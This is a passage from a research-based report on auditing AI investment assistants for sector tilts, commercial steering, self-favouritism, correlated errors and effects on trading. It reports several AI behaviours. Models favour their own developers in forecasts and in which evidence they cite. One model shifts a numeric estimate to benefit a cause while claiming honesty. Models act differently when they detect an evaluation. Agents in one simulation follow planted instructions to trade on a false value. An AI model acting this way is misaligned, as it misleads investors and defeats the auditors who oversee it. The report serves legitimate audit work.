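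Ignoring the correlation would also make too many neutral systems fail the test. If all five wordings always agree, z comes out √5, or about 2.2, times too large, and about 38% of neutral systems would fail instead of the intended 5%.

The simplest remedy is to average the five results for each company and test the 400 averages. Trabelsi and colleagues used an equivalent method for their recommendation lists. They estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of their questions, keeping all five paraphrases of a question together each time. Repeated answers to one prompt also need to be averaged or kept together.

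### Testing the product that customers use

A model can behave differently once a firm has built a product around it. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to match its own name or a rival's with positive and negative words. In the public chatbot, it favoured its own name in 90% of choices against Claude and 98% against Gemini. When the researchers repeated the test through the API, the connection that software developers use, the figures fell to 51% and 53%, no different from chance. Adding one line that identified the model as ChatGPT restored the preference.

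Instructions can also reduce a bias. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, tested whether moral preferences skewed models' numerical estimates. When they added the instructions Anthropic publishes for its Claude app, the bias fell by more than half in two Claude models. An auditor who tests a model only without such instructions could therefore miss a tilt that customers experience, or find one they don't. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) points out that most research on AI shopping advice has this weakness, because it relies on APIs and questions written by researchers.

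Search tools and data feeds can add a tilt of their own. *Fin-Bias* (2026) measured how closely models' investment ratings followed those of human analysts. GPT-5 scored 87.4% with the analyst's rating removed from the text and 94.6% with a rating included. A data feed with generous ratings for one sector could pull an otherwise neutral model toward that sector.

To find the cause of a tilt, the auditor can run the swap test three times: with search and data feeds off, with one saved set of pages and data for both labels, and with everything live. If the tilt appears only in the live run, the system is probably retrieving more favourable material for one sector. If the tilt appears even with search and feeds off, the model or its instructions are causing it.

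CFA Institute recommends testing again whenever the model, tools or data change. An update can reduce one bias and strengthen another. According to Schmitt, newer models were less sensitive to framing and to irrelevant past prices but more averse to losses. A change to the hidden instructions is also a reason to test again, even if the model stays the same.

For each answer, the auditor should save the model version, the full instructions, any customer details, the pages and data retrieved, and the time, so that another auditor can replay the test. Firms may not keep all of this for real customers unless a rule requires it, but such logs are valuable because the auditor can take a sample of real conversations, remove the customers' identities, swap the sector and run them again instead of guessing what customers ask.

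### Traces of deliberate steering

A firm that deploys a model can steer it through hidden instructions, for example to recommend the firm's own funds first. Such a tilt appears in the product but not in the model on its own, and it disappears when the auditor removes the instruction. Contracts, commission tables and payments may then show why the firm wrote the instruction.

Steering of this kind can be powerful. Liu describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues, in which 2,012 people chose e-books. The researchers treated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so quality gave people no reason to prefer them. People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with ordinary search and 61.2% of the time with an AI assistant. Most participants didn't notice the steering. Feedbagel's *Study Finds Most AI Chatbots Prioritize Ad Revenue Over User Welfare* (2026) summarises separate tests in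 which Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a more expensive sponsored product 83% of the time.

A small change in the prompt can remove steering. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models. A short request from the user removed the steering in every model, except when the sponsored product was harmful. An auditor who asks for a table because it is easier to score might therefore miss steering that affects customers who ask ordinary questions.

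Liu's method directly measures steering by commission, and a broker could adapt it. A simulated traveller considers the same holiday twice, once after a message from an agent told it is selling for commission and once after a plain factual description. In the main test, the sales message produced a net 11 extra acceptances in 143 pairs, or 7.7 per 100. Liu chose travellers who were close to accepting, so the average customer would probably respond less. The comparison also does not separate the effect of commission from the effect of persuasive writing. A sharper test would use a sales message both times and change only which product pays the higher commission.

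A firm can also steer customers before it recommends anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) simulates a shopping platform that chooses which questions to ask, while the system that makes the final recommendation has no information about sponsorship. The platform can ask about the feature on which a sponsored product excels and get truthful answers that lead to the wrong product. A broker's assistant could do the same by asking customers how much growth they want but never when they will need the money. An auditor who checked only the final ranking would find it consistent with the customer's answers, so the audit has to cover the whole conversation.

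Some tilts may appear only for certain users. Suppose an assistant favours one sector by eight points, but only for the 10% of customers with the largest balances. The average tilt across all customers is 0.8 points, far too small for a 400-pair test to detect. The auditor therefore needs accounts that differ in age, balance and location, and should test each group separately. An assistant can properly give different customers different advice, but a tilt that depends on something irrelevant to the investment, such as which advertisement brought the customer in, would be hard to defend.

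A developer could train a tilt into a model. The tilt would then tend to appear in every product that uses the model, whichever firm runs it, and no hidden instruction would explain it. An accidental tilt from the training data would look the same from outside. To show intent, an investigator would need the developer's records, such as those showing how it chose training examples or that internal tests revealed the tilt before release.

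To check for content planted by outsiders, the auditor can save the pages the system used for an answer, remove one and ask again. If the system stops praising a small company when a forum thread is removed, that thread probably caused the praise. Removing an honest and informative page can have the same effect, so the auditor still has to find out who wrote the thread and whether anyone paid them. A promoter may also repeat a claim on twenty pages, so that removing any one of them changes nothing and the auditor has to remove them as a group. If the system keeps a memory of past conversations, the auditor should also repeat the test with the memory empty.

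Auditors also need a rule for what counts as a recommendation. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), which tests whether manipulated web pages can win a search agent's endorsement, counts an answer as an endorsement even if it includes a general warning, such as advice to consult a professional. The same rule makes sense for investing, because chatbots attach such warnings to almost everything.

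### Do models favour their own developers?

People can now buy shares in some of the companies whose chatbots they use. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed in November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), and SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok, raised $75 billion in June. Anthropic was also expanding its tools for financial advisers as it prepared to list (Almazora, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, 2026).

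The best evidence on favouritism comes from a test by Betley and colleagues. A user mentions a possible investment in one of six AI companies and asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. The answer should not depend on which company the user names. The researchers collected 21,000 answers from each model, using three wordings. The table shows how much each model's estimate changed when the user named its own developer instead of another company. A lower estimate makes the investment look safer.

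| Model | Change in the estimated chance of a burst |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −6.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −3.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | No bias found |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +1.2 points |

The Claude models favoured Anthropic, while Gemini leaned slightly against Google. Some of the change could come from models answering as if the question were about the named company's prospects. To reduce this effect, Betley and colleagues ran a second test in which the company's name appeared only as a tag on a post about AI research. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still gave more favourable forecasts when the tag named Anthropic. The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude, so the results don't rank developers fairly. The tilt also rose and fell between successive Claude versions, which is another reason to retest after updates.

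A model can also favour its developer through its choice of evidence. In another experiment by Betley and colleagues, a user was deciding between two jobs and asked only for relevant research. Claude Fable 5 often cited a paper on how employees can make their work more interesting, which supports taking a duller job. It did so in 50% of answers when the dull job was at Anthropic, and in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. An investment assistant could tilt a research summary in the same way without explicitly recommending an investment.

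Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, found that models from every provider they tested ranked their own company's products higher than performance benchmarks justified, by 0.2 positions on average. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's models, yet Betley and colleagues found no favouritism in OpenAI's models on the bubble question. Favouritism therefore seems to depend on the task, so finding none on one kind of question is weak evidence that there is none on another.

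Evidence on whether AI systems favour their own developers' shares is still anecdotal. For *Claude says Anthropic's IPO is a buy. ChatGPT disagrees* (Kay and Scribner, 2026), Axios gave Anthropic's filing to Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT 6.1 Sol. Claude recommended buying "at a sensible price" and disclosed its conflict of interest, while GPT recommended against buying. This can't establish favouritism by Claude, because the models may differ in general caution, and GPT may be biased against a competitor of OpenAI. *Models With Bias* (Elliott, 2026) found both Claude and ChatGPT more optimistic about the offering than other analysts, which suggests that Claude's optimism need not come from bias towards its developer.

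To test this properly, an auditor would ask models from several developers to rate the same companies. Suppose Claude gives Anthropic 70 out of 100 and Alphabet, Google's parent, 60, while models from developers with no stake in either give them 66 and 61. Claude rates Anthropic ten points above Alphabet and the other models rate it five points above, so Claude's estimated favouritism is the difference, five points. No published experiment appears to have done this with listed shares. Masking the names would help, though a model might recognise a company as prominent as Anthropic from its accounts.

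Hiding a label seems to work better than asking a model to ignore it. Betley and colleagues had AI coding agents grade answers labeled with the names of different models. Telling the agents to load only what a fair assessment needed removed the bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's. Telling them to load only the questions and answers, without the names, removed it in both.

### Schwab's cash allocations

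US regulators have already punished a firm over a commercially motivated tilt in an automated portfolio, though no language model was involved. In June 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged three subsidiaries of the broker Charles Schwab over its robo-adviser, a service that builds and manages portfolios automatically. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), the service held part of each client's money in cash. Schwab moved the cash to an affiliated bank, which lent it out. Schwab then kept the difference between the interest on the loans and the interest paid to clients.

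From March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab attributed the amount of cash in clients' portfolios to a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" in its disclosures. Its own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would lower clients' returns without lowering their risk. Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's head of enforcement, said the amount was really "decided by how much money the company wanted to make". Schwab's subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million (a $135 million penalty and about $52 million in profits and interest) and to hire an independent consultant to review their disclosures and marketing. They neither admitted nor denied the findings.

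Clients could see how much cash they held, but not what effect Schwab expected the tilt toward cash to have or how much Schwab earned from it. The SEC's case relied on the company's internal analyses, and the charge concerned misleading disclosure, not the holding of cash itself. A swap test could reveal a tilt in an AI adviser, as the cash balance did at Schwab, but an investigator would still need the firm's records to show why the tilt was there. Those records may not exist if the tilt came from training data and nobody at the firm ever measured it.

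### Misleading explanations and altered behaviour

An AI system's stated reasons are a poor substitute for such records. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. They told the models that a donation would go to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. In one example, the good cause would benefit if Claude Opus 4.6 answered below 40 million. The model started at 54 million, then revised its estimate to 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million, repeatedly insisting that it was being honest. Each revision looked plausible on its own. The bias became clear only when the researchers reversed the threshold and compared many answers.

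Developers often show only a summary of a model's reasoning, which can be more misleading than the full reasoning. Betley and colleagues compared the two for Claude Opus 4.8 and found that the summaries acknowledged the donation's influence more often, partly because they left out some of the model's claims to be accurate. Auditors should treat explanations as leads to test. If an assistant attributes a recommendation to low debt, for example, they can raise the debt in the description and check whether the recommendation changes.

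A model may also behave differently during a test. When Betley and colleagues told models that the giraffe question was part of an evaluation, the bias fell in almost all of them, and nearly to zero in Claude Opus 4.7. Without that note, the open-weight Kimi and Qwen models mentioned being tested in a significant share of answers, but the others rarely did. Claude Opus 4.8 showed clear awareness of a test in only about 5% of answers, even in its full reasoning. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so auditors should use ordinary accounts and realistic questions.

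A firm could also recognise an auditor's account and switch off the instructions its AI system follows when answering customers. One check is to resubmit that day's questions from real customers through the audit accounts, with the same customer details, and compare the answers. If the customers' answers lean toward semiconductors and the auditor's do not, the firm has to explain the difference.

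## Do different AI systems make the same recommendations?

AI systems from different companies agree more often than independent advisers would, and they tend to make the same mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from knowledge tests, forecasting questions and simulated trading. The most striking figure from real shares is weaker evidence than it first appears.

Agreement between AI systems matters because their tilts partly cancel unless they are in the same direction. If three equally popular chatbots have technology tilts of +6, −4 and +1 points, the average tilt of their users' money is only +1 point. If the tilts are +6, +4 and +5 points, the average is +5.

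### What a crowd of advisers is worth

Suppose n advisers each recommend a weight for technology. Each one's recommendations vary from case to case with variance σ², and any two advisers have an average correlation of ρ. The average of all n recommendations then has the variance

[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The first term in the brackets on the left is the advisers' own variation, and the second adds up what each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs has in common. A group of k independent advisers would have a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the effective number of independent voters:

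effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Average correlation | 3 advisers | 100 advisers | 1 million advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.40 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.96 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

As the group grows, the effective number of independent advisers approaches 1/ρ. Even with a correlation of 0.05, which most people would never notice, a million advisers are equivalent to about 20 independent ones. If each adviser typically misses the right weight by 10 points, the average recommendation of a million independent advisers would miss it by about 0.01 points. With a correlation of 0.05, the average would miss it by about 2.2 points.

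The formula covers only the part of the advice that varies. If every system puts five percentage points too much into technology in every answer, their average is five points too high, even if the variation in their answers is uncorrelated. An auditor comparing several systems therefore needs both the average tilt and the correlation between systems.

### Three models that almost always say "buy"

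*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) recorded daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly technology companies, from February to November 2026. When all three models made a call on the same stock in a calm market, all three recommended buying 97.0% of the time. After a fall in the Nasdaq-100 index, the figure was 95.6%. A "buy" was counted as correct if the share rose over roughly the next 20 trading days, and a "sell" if it fell. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. A majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as the average single model.

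Three models could produce those numbers without reasoning alike. For example, three advisers who know nothing about any company might each independently say "buy" 99% of the time and "sell" 1% of the time, in a market where 60% of shares rise. All three would say "buy" 97.0% of the time. In those cases, they would all be right when the share rises and all be wrong when it falls, so their errors would have a correlation of 0.96. The formula would give 1.03 effective voters.

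Cohen's kappa is a better measure here because it subtracts the agreement that the models' buying rates would produce by chance. The three random advisers would score about 0, and perfect agreement scores 1. Zhang reports 0.66 in calm markets, but this apparent agreement depends on very few cases. Only three of the 100 calm-market cases included any "sell" recommendation. DeepSeek alone recommended selling in two of them, and all three models did in the third. If all three had recommended buying in that case, no evidence of agreement beyond chance would remain.

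The figures also depend on which cases were compared. Zhang chose the stocks, added to the list during the study, and did not count "hold" as a call. All three models made a call on only 189 occasions, although Gemini, the least active, made 685 calls. "Sell" made up 27.5% of DeepSeek's calls, but DeepSeek issued it in only 6 of the 161 three-way cases that Zhang breaks down by market conditions. Usually, then, when DeepSeek issued a "sell", at least one of the other models made no call. If that model's output was "hold", the comparison left out a real disagreement.

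The ledger shows that Claude and Gemini rarely recommend selling large technology companies. Claude did so in 1.8% of its calls and Gemini in 8.5%. The ledger can't show whether the models prefer the same sectors, because a model that would recommend buying any company would get the same result as one that favors technology. Asking each model to rank companies from every sector would remove this problem, since a model can't rank them all first. The balanced-argument experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which five of six models scored technology highest, comes closer to such a test.

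### Shared mistakes

Evidence from outside finance covers many more models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on one large set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. It looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two accurate models will agree on most questions by being right. On the first set, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random.

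Random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would probably choose the same ones. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. Models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers. Pairs of accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared companies and designs. An investor who consults a second leading chatbot may therefore get a less independent opinion than the different brand suggests.

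Three AI models made similar errors in forecasting, a task close to investing. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so together the three models were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites earlier work in which the correlation between human forecasters was usually 0.1 to 0.3.

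Part of the 0.77 correlation arises because Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome. The outcome is the same for every model, so three forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. The comparison with people is fair only if the earlier work measured error the same way.

Spiro suggests that competing companies' models might agree because they have overlapping training data, similar designs and similar training toward answers that people prefer. Some evidence supports the first explanation. The topics on which human forecasters were overconfident or underconfident before ChatGPT's release closely matched those of the models, which suggests that the models learned these habits from human writing. But the comparison covers only five topics.

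The evidence on preference training is more direct. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of the same model before and after this training. The correlation between the errors of separate copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. This finding better explains agreement between copies of one model than agreement between models from different companies.

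Begin and colleagues also measured how much mixing models helps. Ten copies of one small model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and simulated markets with 5 to 40 copies were no more accurate than a single copy. The correlation fell to 0.40 across four model families, which would make ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. The questions test common misconceptions, which probably raises the correlation, and the models were much weaker than today's leading chatbots.

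### Agreement in trading tasks

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. Sensible traders should agree on buying an underpriced share, so the researchers estimated how each model responded to the price gap, removed that part of its decisions, and measured the correlation in what was left.

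The correlation was higher between more capable models, but sharing a provider made no significant difference. Averaging any number of models could not reduce the variance below about half that of a single model, which is roughly the reduction from averaging two independent traders.

These results come from 21 pairs of models, but each model appears in six pairs, so the link with capability is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.001 implies. The variation left after removing the price gap also isn't all error, so two models that both respond sensibly to a change in analysts' views would look correlated too.

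### Do AI traders copy the crowd?

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026) provides the main evidence against AI herding. It repeats a 2009 experiment by Cipriani and Guarino, using four language models in place of financial professionals. A share starts at a price of 50 and turns out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees what earlier traders did, and states what they would do after a good signal and after a bad one. A trader is herding if they would buy in both cases after most others have bought.

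In the simpler version, following the signal is always the best choice. The models did so fully in 61% of decisions, and the professionals in 46%. In the second version, traders who receive a signal know that something has happened to the company, but the dealer who sets the price does not. The price therefore moves too slowly, and copying earlier traders can be profitable. The results were further apart:

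| Second version | Professionals | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the signal | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Herded | 6.2% | 0% |
| Refused to trade on either signal | 16.5% | 0% |

The professionals herded fairly rarely themselves, so much of the gap comes from people who declined to trade.

The models' independence was partly a mistake. In one round, the price had reached 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used only the signal's 70% accuracy, valuing the share at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. A trader who also considered the earlier trades would have valued it at 96 or 83, respectively, and bought in both cases. Herding was the most profitable choice in about 37% of the AI decisions, but the models never chose it.

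When Hansen and Lee explicitly guided the models toward maximising profit, the models herded profitably in 47% of decisions. The result therefore depends on the instructions, and a professional trading firm is likely to give similar ones. All four models also date from early 2025 or before. A newer model might reason well enough to work out the value of the trading history without help, and herd as a result.

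Even the models' use of their own signals depended on which colour meant good news. They followed the signal 98.5% of the time when green meant good news and red meant bad, but only 50.8% of the time when the colours were reversed. In a quarter of decisions with reversed colours, they bought on bad news and sold on good.

### Agreement without copying

Hansen and Lee's results are compatible with those on correlated errors, because the two kinds of study measure different sources of herding. In Hansen and Lee's trading game, each trader gets a separate signal, and the game tests whether traders copy one another. Studies of correlated errors ask every model the same question to test for a common cause of the models' errors.

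The trait that Hansen and Lee found, relying on one's own information, protects a market only when that information differs from trader to trader. Suppose 100 AI traders never copy anyone and always follow a signal that is right 70% of the time. If their signals are independent, about 70 traders will be right, and the majority will almost never be wrong. If they all receive the same signal, they will all make the same trade, and 30% of the time they will all be wrong.

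People who ask a chatbot for five good shares usually have no private information about companies. The chatbot bases its answer on training data and web pages that are the same for all its users and largely the same for competing models. AI advice could therefore send many people into the same sector, even if it produces fewer bubbles in which people buy because others are buying.

Experiments can separate the two sources of agreement by changing one at a time. Hansen and Lee's game varies what earlier traders did. *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* varies the proportion of retrieved documents that agents have in common. The agents see identical market data and cannot communicate, so any extra agreement must come from the documents. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes a stress test by Apte in which shared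 prompts also concentrated agents' trades.

Whether agreement does harm depends on the quality of the information the AI systems share. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market for one share, the price stayed closer to the share's true value when AI agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then gave every agent the same eight comments, each containing the false claim that the stated fair value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were AI agents, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times what it was when all the traders acted at random. The test was severe because the comments also included instructions to trade on the lower value.

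AI agents can also amplify a fall in prices even without false information. In a simulation by Wang and Saxena, 400 agents running a model that sells when prices drop deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. This can happen without the agents intending to copy one another, because each sale lowers the price the others respond to.

AI investors don't move together in every simulation. *Ex Machina* simulated investors deciding when to withdraw from a fund, where early withdrawals by some give others a reason to leave. Simple trial-and-error learning programs tended to withdraw together too early. Language models' beliefs varied more, which made them less coordinated.

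According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), no experiment has tested whether AI agents become more likely to follow one another when markets are under stress. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, found no study that applied the standard measures of herding to agents trading in live markets.

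## Has access to chatbots changed how investors trade?

Investors trade less during ChatGPT outages, so some evidently rely on it. Researchers disagree about how it affects their trading. Some evidence suggests that it makes individual investors trade alike and overreact, while other evidence suggests that it helps investors absorb information and makes prices more accurate. No study has yet shown that chatbots have moved money toward a particular sector.

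### Outages as natural experiments

Investors who use chatbots may be younger, more confident or keener on technology shares than those who don't, so comparing the two groups' portfolios can't show what the chatbot changed. Researchers can get around this problem by comparing trading during a ChatGPT outage with trading at the same time on ordinary days. When a software fault takes ChatGPT offline, its users lose access for a reason unrelated to the stock market.

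*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) is the most detailed study of this kind. It covers 21 full ChatGPT outages that overlapped with US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. The outages took up between 16 and 390 minutes of trading time, with an average of about 100. The study divides the trading day into five-minute intervals and compares each interval in an outage with the same clock time on the previous five trading days for the same share. On 20 March 2023, for example, ChatGPT failed at 12:41 and stayed down past the close, which gave 40 intervals. The comparison days were 13, 14, 16 and 17 March, because ChatGPT had another outage on the 15th. This design controls for fixed differences between companies and for the usual pattern of trading over the day.

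Public trading records don't identify investors, so He inferred which trades came from individuals. US brokers often send individuals' orders to off-exchange dealers, who improve the price by a fraction of a cent. An off-exchange purchase at $20.098, just below $20.10, therefore probably came from an individual. After dropping stocks with little retail trading, He had 1.56 million observations of 2,340 stocks.

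The sample is smaller than it looks, because those observations come from 21 outage days and at most 105 comparison days. Four outages, all in 2023, account for half of the outage time. The study's calculations allow for correlation between observations from the same day, but a few unusual days could still affect the results.

The method also requires that market events don't cause the outages. OpenAI's incident reports list causes for 11 of them, such as software bugs, database trouble and a power failure at a data centre. A surge in users could also cause an outage, and on a day of big news some of those users might be investors. However, the fall in trading barely changed when He left out days with company news, or outages that coincided with major economic announcements.

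### Less trading and less movement in common

The table gives He's main results. The t-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and it works like the z in the swap test. Whether positive or negative, a t-statistic larger than about 2 in size is significant at the usual 5% level, and one between about 1.65 and 2 is significant only at the weaker 10% level.

| Measure | Change during outages | t-statistic |
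|---|---|---|
| Shares traded by individuals | −5.6% | −2.30 |
| Number of trades by individuals | −6.3% | −2.40 |
| Disagreement: market-adjusted turnover | +0.107 | 3.10 |
| Disagreement: unexplained volume | +0.064 | 2.66 |
| Common component of returns, within industries | −6.7 points | −11.42 |
| Common component of returns, whole market | −5.6 points | −3.09 |
| Common component of individuals' orders, whole market | −0.2 points | −0.73 |
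| One-sidedness of individuals' orders | +0.5 points | 1.36 |

During ChatGPT outages, there were about four fewer trades out of 65 in an average interval. A check that dated each outage a day earlier also found falls in trading. These were not statistically significant, but they were 43% as large as the real falls for shares traded and 58% as large for the number of trades. All the comparison days come before the outage, so some of the measured fall may be a downward drift in trading from day to day rather than an effect of losing ChatGPT.

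He infers disagreement from trading volume, reasoning that people who disagree about a share trade it with each other. Market-adjusted turnover is the fraction of a company's shares that individuals trade, minus the same fraction for the whole market. Unexplained volume is trading by individuals beyond what the time of day and the size of the price move would predict. Both measures rose while individuals traded less, so the market-wide and predicted figures must have fallen further. This makes market-adjusted turnover hard to interpret. Its average is well below zero, which suggests that the market-wide figure includes professional trading. If professionals cut back more than individuals did, the measure would rise without anyone changing their opinion.

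The common component comes from principal component analysis, which finds the single pattern of movement that accounts for the most variation across a group of shares. If every share in an industry rose and fell in step, that pattern would explain nearly all of the variation. In He's data, it explained 20.8% of the variation within industries on comparison days and 14.1% during outages. Across the whole market, it explained 17.0% and 11.4%. He concludes that ChatGPT acts as a "belief homogenizer", giving many investors similar views of many shares at once. The share of each company's price movement that market or industry returns can explain also fell during outages, but this drop was statistically significant only at the 10% level.

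Returns reflect everyone's trades and all the day's news, so they are indirect evidence about individuals who use ChatGPT. The same analysis was also applied to individuals' order imbalance, which is purchases minus sales, divided by purchases plus sales. Within industries, the common component of this imbalance fell from 2.5% to 1.5%. Across the market, it went from 3.2% to 3.0%, which is no detectable change.

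During ChatGPT outages, individuals' orders in a given share became very slightly more one-sided, by a statistically insignificant amount. If ChatGPT made individuals herd, their orders should have become less one-sided. He relies instead on the finding that order imbalance became more volatile during outages, which suggests that ChatGPT normally steadies the flow of orders. The increase was only about 1.3%, and some or all of it could be mechanical, because an imbalance calculated from fewer trades is noisier. If every trade were a coin toss, 6% fewer trades would make the imbalance about 3% more volatile.

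The outages may also have fallen on calmer days, which could explain the results on returns. He found that market-level volatility was 27.5% lower during outages, industry-level volatility 20.6% lower and company-level volatility 12.1% lower. These are large drops to attribute to a 6% fall in individuals' trading. The comparison days for the outage of 20 March 2023 fell in the week after Silicon Valley Bank failed, when bank shares swung violently. A return to calmer trading would have reduced both volatility and the tendency of shares to move together, whether or not ChatGPT was working.

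### Evidence of overreaction

To find out whether individuals who traded alike were right, He examined prices after they had sold heavily. The price should fall and stay down if the sellers were well informed, but fall and then recover if they were overreacting.

On the comparison days, heavy selling preceded further falls over the next 5 to 15 minutes and a recovery over three to five days, as expected if investors were overreacting. During outages, both the initial fall and the recovery were weaker. But the differences between outages and comparison days are significant only at the 10% level for horizons of up to three days, and the five-day difference isn't significant. When He removed the part of selling that was predictable from earlier orders and returns, the three-day result became much stronger (t = 2.79), while the others were significant only at the 10% level or not significant.

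In the same study, the outage effect was weaker for companies with a larger amount of recent news. This fits the idea that ChatGPT's answers vary more when it has more material to draw on, though the study's data did not include any of those answers.

The results for buying matter more for sector steering, because an investor has to buy shares to move into a sector. He's discussion reports no significant change for buying, but the estimates include one. Buying during outages preceded worse returns over three days than buying on comparison days did (t = −2.79). By He's reasoning, this would mean that ChatGPT reduced overreaction among buyers. Only one of the seven horizons shows a significant result, so it may be chance, but the result makes it hard to claim that ChatGPT causes overreaction in general.

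### The same evidence, read as lost information

*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) used the same method and reached a more favourable conclusion. The researchers studied eight outages between February and August 2023 and measured trading by all investors, not just individuals. Two articles from their university, Singapore Management University, differ on how much trading volume fell. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* gives a fall of roughly 10%, and Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market* gives roughly 6%.

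According to Chong, trading did not fall markedly until about 30 minutes after a ChatGPT outage began, so investors were probably using ChatGPT for analysis and not to place orders. This agrees with a survey by Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, in which investors used generative AI mainly to gather and interpret financial data (reported in *When Machines Disagree*, Cheng, Hu and Li, 2026). The fall in trading was sharper for companies that had just released news, and larger among institutions than among individuals.

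Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that price impact, the amount by which a trade moves the price, fell during outages, as did the variance of returns. In the 2024 version of the paper, they also reported a narrower bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell. A separate study by He found the same pattern, with price impact down 15% and effective spreads down 4.4%. The two studies agree on these results but explain them differently.

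In Cheng, Lin and Zhao's explanation, dealers lose money to customers who know more about a company, and charge every customer a wider spread to cover the loss. If an outage sends some of these informed customers away, dealers can charge less, so narrower spreads are a sign that less information is reaching the market. In He's explanation, individuals without ChatGPT go back to trading against recent price moves, buying after overnight falls and selling after overnight rises. This makes it easier for others to trade and narrows the spread. In support of this, He found that the tendency strengthened during outages.

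Both explanations predict the same change in spreads, so a better test is whether the price changes that follow AI-assisted trading last. The evidence from He that they reverse is mostly weak, as described above. Cheng, Lin and Zhao report that AI-assisted trading makes prices reflect a company's underlying prospects more accurately in the long run. The 2024 version of their paper measured such trading at each company by how much the company's trading volume changed during ChatGPT outages. Companies where ChatGPT matters more may differ in other ways, so this result is also open to question.

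Both accounts could be right, but about different investors. A fund analyst who uses ChatGPT to get through a long filing faster may trade on real information, while thousands of individuals who ask about the same share may act on the same simple summary. The data in He's study can't fully separate these groups. The order measures cover only individuals, but spreads, volatility and returns reflect everyone's trading, including that of the institutions that cut back most in Cheng, Lin and Zhao's study.

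Evidence on professional investors fits the first half of this picture. In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, Sheng and colleagues compared changes in performance at funds that adopted generative AI and funds that did not. Hedge funds that adopted it earned abnormal returns 2–4% a year higher than those that didn't, while other kinds of fund saw no gain. The researchers attribute the advantage to the funds' AI staff and to ChatGPT's strength in analysing information about individual companies. Because this advantage comes from distinguishing between companies, it should not push money into one sector. However, funds choose whether to adopt AI, and those that did may have been improving anyway.

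The number of users may also matter. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* describes a model in which AI at first makes orders more informative, but users' shared errors matter more as adoption grows. In its data, efficiency gains peak about 10.5 months after ChatGPT's launch, around October 2023. All the outages Cheng, Lin and Zhao studied came before that peak, but so did 14 of He's 21, so timing can explain only part of the difference between the two studies. Cheng also says in Lee's article that the efficiency gains came while relatively few people were using ChatGPT to trade. Cheng warns that there would "only be one voice in the market" if nearly everyone relied on one tool.

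### Italy's ban and the months after launch

Italy blocked ChatGPT for about a month in spring 2023, which created a longer natural experiment. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found that bid-ask spreads on Italian shares widened during the ban, the opposite of what happened in the US outages. Analysts based in Italy also issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. The effect of AI on spreads may depend on how long people go without it, because a month-long ban can reduce the supply of research, while a two-hour outage mainly interrupts people who are reading it.

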